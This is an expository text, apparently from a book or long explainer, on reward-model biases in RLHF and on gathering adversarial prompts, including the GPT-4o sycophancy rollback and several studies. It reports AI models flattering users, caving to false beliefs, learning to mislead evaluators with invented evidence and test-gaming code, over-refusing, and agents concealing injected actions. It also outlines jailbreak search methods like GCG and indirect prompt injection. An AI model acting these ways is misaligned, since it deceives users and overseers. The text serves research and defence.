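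The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. The team traced this to the comparisons that were easiest to learn. The reward models gave the two responses nearly even odds in most pairs, and in the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer response was mostly the one labelled as better.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer responses. But picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those responses were longer still. The team suggests that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the length-trained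 policy had to add more description to reach the target length.

The effect of length is hard to isolate because length usually varies with other features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature without changing the others (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). For each of five features, they compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial AI judges with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs of responses. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

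People liked the lists too, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so the preference for lists is hard to call a mistake. But the test used one-sentence questions, which lists often suit. Training could lead a model to also use lists where they are out of place, such as in a wedding toast.

### Confident tone

The reward models did much worse on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In a sample of their training data, a response with jargon was preferred to one without it only 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers do well because broad statements are harder to prove wrong.

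A response's confident tone can itself mislead people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from annotators. One group of annotators rated overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

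Annotators missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses. They also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Across all responses, the correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this figure doesn't measure the bias alone. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias, though the researchers knew what they were testing.

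### Position and opening words

Position bias persists in recent AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three judges all favoured the second response when the order was random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. People chose it almost exactly half the time.

The three judges also agreed with one another about 80% of the time, but with people only about 70% of the time. They may share biases that a majority vote among them wouldn't remove, although noisy human labels could produce the same gap.

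The first few words of a response can also influence its score too much. Lambert lists this as a common problem, called prefix bias. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested a narrow version of it by adding statements of identity to the start of otherwise unchanged responses. A reward model trained on legal advice from the SHP forum data scored a response higher with "I am a woman" at the start than without it 98.8% of the time.

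That figure measures the effect's consistency but not its strength, because even a tiny bonus decides between otherwise identical texts. But the bonus was large enough to change real comparisons. Adding the phrase only to the worse response cut the reward model's accuracy from 79% to about 61%.

The bias came mainly from the preference data. Different base models favoured different identities before training on it, but similar ones afterwards. Reward models trained on forum data scored "I am a woman" above "I am a man", and both above no statement. Those trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which a model wrote the responses, scored no statement highest. Few real responses start with such statements, so the test mainly shows how easily irrelevant words can affect a score.

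### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when the user said they were unsure.

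The team looked for a cause in Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But winning 56% of comparisons instead of 50% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the model giving the favored response rather than the other by 11.

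*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a model agree more often with a false belief in a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher across the original model's agreeing responses than across its corrections. Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing always scores 0.2 points higher, training with β at 0.1 raises agreement to 65%. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same gap raises agreement to just 0.7%, so a model that almost always corrects the false belief is fairly safe.

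Average scores can mislead, because training can increase a behavior that scores worse on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.8. Agreeing responses average −0.1, and gentle training (β = 1) lowers their share from 20% to 19%. Harder training (β = 0.1) raises it to 99%, because the policy shifts toward the rare agreeing responses that score 0.8.

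The team also added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and tested public reward models on them. For each prompt, it sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

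Sycophancy may also have causes other than preference labels. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. They looked at whether a model drops its stated answer when the user objects, and found this behavior largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. Because post-training also includes imitation of written demonstrations, this result doesn't show that the preference stage is responsible.

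#### Flattery and self-agreement

Obvious flattery seems to appeal more to AI judges than to people. In the matched pairs, where a typical addition was praise for an "insightful question", people chose the flattering version about half the time, and AI judges roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it, so it's unclear whether subtler agreement would have fooled more people.

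Annotators may also favour agreement because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels from the person who wrote the prompt, as in Anthropic's 2022 data, produce more sycophantic models than labels from somebody else.

### Errors that annotators can't see

An annotator with no stake in a false claim may still not recognise that it is false. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers convincing defences of common misconceptions alongside corrections that explained the mistake. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. For the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the defence higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each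 defence from 4,096 attempts.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training could produce such answers without anyone asking for them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

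| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers people accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers people accepted afterwards | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators thought to try. One of its programs passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Evaluators didn't put less effort into judging the trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

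When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the flawed reward had probably caused the misleading answers. But the evaluators worked under time limits, so the experiment provides strong evidence about rushed judgments and little evidence about careful ones. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and evaluators already misjudged more than 40% of the answers before training.

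### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

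The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

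A small change in the weight given to user ratings can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 0.3 points below an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.5 points above. The flattering response gets the higher combined reward once ratings make up more than three-eighths of the total weight. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results with each change removed in turn, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

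The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, so they could share the bias in the new reward. An answer that users liked because it flattered them would have scored well in the trials and under the reward.

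Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with honesty or personality block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction, and to sometimes offer volunteers an early version. The company made these commitments within days of the rollback, before it could have measured whether they worked.

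### Reducing the biases

#### Pairs that isolate a feature

Pairs like the matched pairs used to measure a bias can also be used to train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had the suspect feature, added it to the rejected response, and trained reward models on the edited comparisons. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

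The reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. A developer should compare a reward model's preferences with people's before deciding which features to penalise. The training pairs differed in quality as well as in the feature, and the team didn't train a policy to see whether its responses improved.

Kumar and colleagues taught reward models to ignore a feature instead of penalising it. They made three copies of every comparison, added random identity statements to both responses and kept the original label. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, and some of the benefit carried over from statements about race to statements about gender. However, the developer has to know which feature to vary, and the models came to prefer responses with no statement at all.

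#### Balanced data and corrections for length

Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by removing comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the policy trained on balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and still beat the policy trained on the original data 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced-data policy won only 44% of the time, and the correlation between the reward model's scores and length barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing discards data, and the reward model can still learn to favor length from the easiest pairs.

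Subtracting a length penalty from the reward also gave poor results. On two of the three datasets, training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, responses shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the policy trained without the penalty. The judges' own preference for longer responses may have lowered that win rate.

Length-controlled scoring is more useful for testing a finished model. Comparing only responses of similar length, as in the last row of the first table, showed that almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT came from length. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 stop a model from winning through length alone, but they can also penalise an answer that is longer because it is more thorough.

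#### A penalty for agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. If agreeing always scores 0.2 points higher, λ is 0.2. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. It also leaves the policy as sycophantic as the original model. The developer needs a program that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to imply agreement in ways the program misses.

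#### Help with checking facts

More accurate labels could greatly reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each of their hardest misconceptions and kept the highest-scoring one. When Claude 2's reward model scored the answers, about 75% of those selected still supported the misconception, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

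Real aids fall well short of that ideal. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 produced better training data with search engines and AI assistance, but that experiment didn't measure how many false claims they caught. Wen and colleagues let evaluators run programs and write their own tests, but the evaluators still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs written by the trained model. A tool helps only if the annotator has time to use it and knows what to check.

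#### Separate labels for style and substance

A single overall rating doesn't show how much each quality affected it. Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with separate labels for ten kinds of error and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. A developer with separate labels can give accuracy more weight than tone.

But the separate labels were biased too. The researchers tested this by showing annotators responses written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less factual than the others, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them, probably because a bad first impression affected every answer on the form. The effect of confident tone also appeared in labels that covered only factual errors. Having a separate person check the facts, with sources and enough time, might help, but it would cost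 more, and the researchers didn't test it.

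## Gathering adversarial prompts and triggers

Developers gather adversarial prompts separately from ordinary ones. They can pay people to write attacks, offer prizes for them, have other models write them, or search for them with an optimisation algorithm. Someone then has to judge which attacks worked.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made for Anthropic, about eight times as large as the closest earlier collection. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, then tried to make a model "behave badly" in a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and also produced a preference record.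 At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The workers didn't know which type of model they were attacking. Some models had almost no protection, some had a prompt with 14 examples of good behaviour, some used rejection sampling to avoid harmful responses, and some had been trained with RLHF. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompt with 14 examples hardly helped, which surprised the team because it had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. Unlike a fixed list, a person can change tactics after seeing a refusal.

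Crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Paying them cost at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 per attack and $4.40 per reported success. Engineers' time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

The attacks are less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people produced 80% of them, and some workers reused one template, changing only a word or two, because they earned more by finishing faster. Nobody tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that the dataset lacks, such as asking the model to play a malicious character.

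### Why choosing the worse response taught good behaviour poorly

When there are only two responses, picking the more harmful one also identifies the less harmful one, so the label loses no information. But the conversation then continues from the more harmful response. Suppose a user asks for help stealing a neighbour's parcels, and one response refuses while the other suggests a time of day. The worker picks the second, so in every later comparison the model has already started helping. The data then has no example of what a good model should do when the user tries again after a refusal.

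Bai and colleagues found that, as a result, models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like after the first turn. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and try to talk the user out of the plan.

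Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues recommend that later collectors who want to train a harmless assistant have workers mainly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. This explores failures less thoroughly and can confuse workers. In early trials, workers who had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful response sometimes made mistakes, so the instructions need to explain the conflict. A developer could avoid some of this by asking workers separately which response is better and which response the conversation should continue from.

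### Warnings, topics and pay

Before collecting attacks, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They then gave their own workers specific warnings about what they might see, let them choose their topics, and encouraged them to take breaks and alternate between this work and less unpleasant tasks.

Workers who review other people's attacks can't choose the subject, so the team thought reviewing was riskier than writing attacks. It gave this work only to a small group from Upwork whom it knew better. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. The team paid reviewers by the hour, at least $20, because the experts had warned that quotas add to the stress. It still paid attackers on Mechanical Turk by the task, at $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations,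 which it estimated came to at least $15 an hour.

In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 out of 4, and how attentive they felt at 1.73. These results are reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the 49 answers came from 15 people, and anyone distressed by the work could have left it or ignored the survey. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teaming puts a particular strain on people because they repeatedly play malicious characters, imagine harms and then document them. It also argues that employers and sponsors should treat mental health support as a matter of workplace safety.

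Letting people avoid topics protects them but leaves gaps in the data. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects in Anthropic's collection. A developer that needs attacks on these subjects has to assign somebody to write them, and should expect to give that person more support.

### Experts and public competitions

A crowdworker can ask how to make an explosive but usually can't tell whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested bringing in specialist organisations. An expert covers fewer subjects than a crowdworker but knows what a capable attacker would ask next.

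Knowledge of a language can matter as much as technical knowledge. IMDA (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports an example from a government challenge in which getting a model to reveal protected information took 58 techniques and more than an hour in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This is a single comparison, but a team attacking only in English would have missed the Khmer failure.

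Public competitions attract people who are good at attacking models, so organizers don't have to identify them in advance. The security company Gray Swan ran two large competitions, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

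| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The targets were agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Participants in the first competition could attack directly through the chat, or indirectly by hiding instructions in something the agent would read (indirect prompt injection). Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The second competition allowed only indirect attacks and usually required the agent's final answer to hide what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

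The prizes work out at about $2.80 and $4.60 per successful attack, similar to what Anthropic paid its crowdworkers in 2022, although the competition models were far stronger. This is partly because most participants earned nothing. In the first competition, Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of those who took part. The ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a new version would offer $300,000.

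Prize rules affect what a competition collects. A prize for the most successes encourages people to reuse whatever works, while a prize for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario encourages them to try something new. The first competition offered both, along with prizes for finding over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests). Reuse was still common in the second competition. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked across 21 scenarios and 9 models.

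Attacks that beat robust models were especially useful because they often worked on other models too. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks didn't always work a second time on the same model, so a developer should test each one repeatedly before relying on it.

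*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that CAISI, a US government centre, supports these competitions because real attackers keep adapting to new defences, unlike a fixed set of attacks. The one it describes wasn't fully realistic, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. A criminal would have to guess or find out these details.

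Few developers can train on the results. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Restricting the release keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but also from small developers who might want to defend against them.

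### Prompts written by models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write adversarial prompts. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method built on an existing set of human-written attacks and exposed several kinds of failure, including offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data.

Methods of this kind usually start with instructions or example prompts. One model writes new prompts, the target model responds, and a classifier scores the responses for harm. The output is a collection of prompts that received high scores. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, express the goal as finding the prompt x with the highest value of

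E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the target gives response y, and R(y) is that response's harm score. The formula uses an average because the target may respond differently each time. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one 0, a prompt that works three times in ten has a value of 0.3.

A search that optimizes only for success can return hundreds of versions of one attack. Rainbow Teaming therefore also selects for variety. It starts with a set of prompts, has a model rewrite them, and keeps strong examples of many different kinds. Diao and colleagues, who describe the method, argue that the results still resemble the starting prompts.

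AutoRed instead gives a model descriptions of imaginary people and has it write prompts from their points of view. In the first stage, six small models answer each prompt and a safety classifier counts the harmful answers, giving a score from 0 to 6. The team then trained another model to predict this score from the prompt alone, so the system could judge new prompts without generating answers. Prompts with low predicted scores go back for rewriting. The output was 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6 and 6,342 with a predicted score of 5.

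The 820 prompts drew harmful responses from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time, although neither was among the six models. Prompts from four public collections of human red teaming succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-4o and less than 1% on Claude. ReNeLLM, an automated method that rewrites existing prompts, succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4o but only 10% on Claude.

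This comparison doesn't show that models write better attacks than people. The human prompts came from fixed public lists, which developers may have used in training, and nobody adapted them to the target. Llama Guard 2 classified the final results. If it also did the scoring in the first stage, the search would have selected prompts whose answers it misclassified as harmful, which may have inflated AutoRed's results. Llama-3-70B flagged a risk in only 16% of the 820 prompts, compared with more than 99% of those in StrongREJECT, one of the human collections. The 820 prompts may be well disguised, or some may not be very harmful.

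### Searching for triggers

Researchers have searched for adversarial triggers since at least 2019, when Eric Wallace and colleagues found some that made language models produce wrong or offensive output. A search uses a batch of requests and, usually, access to the model's internal calculations. It scores each candidate string by how much the string raises the probability of the unwanted output across the batch, and returns the best one found. A string doesn't have to make sense to score well, so the result often looks like gibberish.

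GCG, a method from 2023, searches for strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Many of these strings are gibberish, so developers can block them with a filter for improbable text. AutoDAN, a later method, searches for more natural wording to get past such filters. A model trained only on gibberish triggers may just learn to refuse prompts that contain gibberish, so developers would want to include natural-sounding triggers too.

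Triggers don't always work well. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used GCG with 520 harmful requests on each of two small Meta models. A human annotator judged that it succeeded on 4.2% of the requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3. Diao and colleagues add that such attacks often depend on the model used in the search. A trigger is also less useful as training data than it may seem, because attaching one string to 1,000 requests gives 1,000 examples of a single weakness.

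### Comparing the sources

| Source | Cost | Variety | Realism | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | About $4.40 in labour per reported success in 2022 | Many topics, but a few people write most attacks | Real conversations with little specialist knowledge | Unknown for the 2022 attacks |
| Experts | High hourly rates | Narrow but detailed | High within their field | Little evidence |
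| Competitions | About $3 to $5 in prizes per success, plus running costs | Many ideas, with heavy reuse of the best | Determined attackers, but with unusually good information | Strong from robust models to weaker ones |
| Model-written prompts | Mostly computing | Wide, within what the writing model and classifier can handle | May not resemble what real attackers write | Strong for AutoRed, uneven for other methods |
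| Optimised triggers | Computing and usually access to the model's internals | Low | Text that only a deliberate attacker would use | Often poor |

People are better able to discover a new kind of attack, and models can then produce thousands of variations on it cheaply. A developer that relies only on automation is likely to find more of the kinds of attack that its starting prompts and classifier already cover.

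### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. People can disagree about whether an attempt succeeded even when they read the same conversation. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks on the scale from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted only ratings of 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 without the attacker's rating.

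Automated judges disagree too. Wan and colleagues gave the 1,040 responses from their GCG test to eight judges that earlier papers had used. The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses (89%), but nearly all of those were attacks that had obviously failed. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator considered successful.

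Here is how four of the judges compared with the annotator:

| Judge | Attacks it called successful | Share the annotator also called successful | Successes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 60% | 7 of 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 69% | 3 of 48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 82% | 21 of 48 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 22% | 35 of 48 |

Some of the differences are mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool checked each response without the request, and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other differences arise because judges cover different categories. The same tool has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successes it missed.

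The judges also differ in what they assess. Some assess whether the model did as the attacker asked, and others whether the response could cause harm. If an attacker asks for a fake news story and the model writes an obvious joke, the model has complied, but the joke is unlikely to deceive anyone. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a judge that looks for plausible harm doesn't. The study's annotator counted steps for weapons or hacking as a success even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was believable.

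The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a success. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. With the HarmBench classifier, the attack success rate was higher on Llama-2 (4.4%) than on Llama-3 (1.9%), although this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. With OpenAI's tool, the rate was lower on Llama-2 (3.5%) than on Llama-3 (7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the models. Large differences were more reliable. With all eight judges, a second attack, which edits the model's internals to suppress refusals, was far more successful than GCG.

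A single author provided the human labels, so they aren't definitive either. GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, agreed most closely with that author, with a kappa of 0.81. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, choose a judge that fits it, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and report the exact prompt and cutoff.

Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded affect training as well as measurement. If a judge labels a good refusal as harmful, the developer may train the model not to refuse. If the judge misses a successful attack, the model's failure stays uncorrected.

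Attacks on agents can be easier to label because a program can check whether the agent took a forbidden action, which doesn't require an opinion about harm. The second competition used such a check in most scenarios. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack had to score above 7. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't test it on the new data. In the first competition, participants could appeal an automated verdict to government experts.

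### Reused datasets and narrow definitions of harm

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judge to decide what counted as harmful.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners about the datasets they use for red teaming. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Some reused a dataset because little else was available, others because they could compare their results with earlier papers. Those who reused a dataset also adopted its list of harms, which they rarely questioned. One practitioner, however, removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels.

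Reusing a dataset also repeats its gaps. Interviewees complained that many prompts in AdvBench differ only superficially, and that BeaverTails mostly consists of the same harmful actions reworded. AdvBench was the most reused dataset in Wan and colleagues' review, so the weaknesses of its 520 requests affect much of the field. Even selecting prompts from a dataset requires judging harm. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious.

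Nineteen of the 22 studied only single requests. A model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it after several harmless-looking turns, and a dataset of single requests can't reveal this. Harm also depends on where people live and what language they use. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another researcher asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use damages eyesight. The English answer was harsh and exaggerated the danger, while the Chinese one dismissed the concern.

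None of the interviewees had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science, though several wanted help from specialists, for instance to judge whether instructions for making a poison were accurate. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so this may not be typical of the leading AI companies, which have more money for experts. Unlike company staff, academics also risk losing access to models. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory because its research involved generating harmful content.

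## Training on adversarial examples and testing the result

Once attackers have found a model's failures, the developer has to correct them. The usual method is a loop:

1. People or programs attack the current model.
2. Annotators or an AI judge label which attacks worked.
3. The developer writes or selects the response that the model should have given.
4. It mixes these examples with ordinary training data.
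5. It retrains the model.
6. The attackers try again on the new version.

The third step depends on the kind of model. A classifier only sorts text into categories, so the correct label is enough to train it. An assistant needs an example of a good answer, and marking its original answer as harmful doesn't provide one. If someone gets it to help steal a neighbour's parcels by calling the request a film scene, a good answer might be a scene with no usable advice.

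### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this loop to train a story filter. The filter became harder to fool but did no better on an ordinary test. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

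The classifier's initial training data consisted of 166,210 snippets from fan fiction, each with a continuation. Contractors labelled about 10% of them as injurious. Three rounds of attacks followed:

| Round | How the team got the snippets | Training snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attacks | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
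| Paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded manual attacks, and the team kept versions that the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | A tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why labelling has to be a separate step. Contractors submitted only snippets they believed contained an injury, but the labellers found an injury in fewer than half of the manual attacks. If the team had treated every submission as containing an injury, it would have taught the classifier to reject harmless text.

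To compare the classifiers fairly, the team removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added. By the end, 18,910 of the 166,210 training snippets (11%) came from attacks. Training on these adversarial snippets doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure with the rewriting tool, to 26 minutes. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

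The ordinary test couldn't show this improvement, because the first and last classifiers each missed only two of its 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%. If training had halved the rate, the team would have expected one miss instead of two, a difference indistinguishable from luck. To detect such a change reliably, the team would have needed tens of thousands of injuries. Since only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained one, people would have had to label about a million snippets.

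The final classifier still made mistakes. The contractors' attacks on it tended to be borderline cases, such as a scene implying that a character's father had already died. But when the researchers used the same tool, they found explicit injuries that the classifier accepted. The 26 minutes is therefore how long these contractors took to find a fairly mild failure, and a more skilled or determined attacker might cause much worse failures.

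The classifier missed so few ordinary injuries largely because its threshold was so strict. It rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury, including roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly mattered for stories, because the system could keep generating sentences until one passed, and raters liked the results about as much as unfiltered text. A chat assistant can't replace a user's question with a safer one, so the same threshold would leave many people without an answer.

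### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

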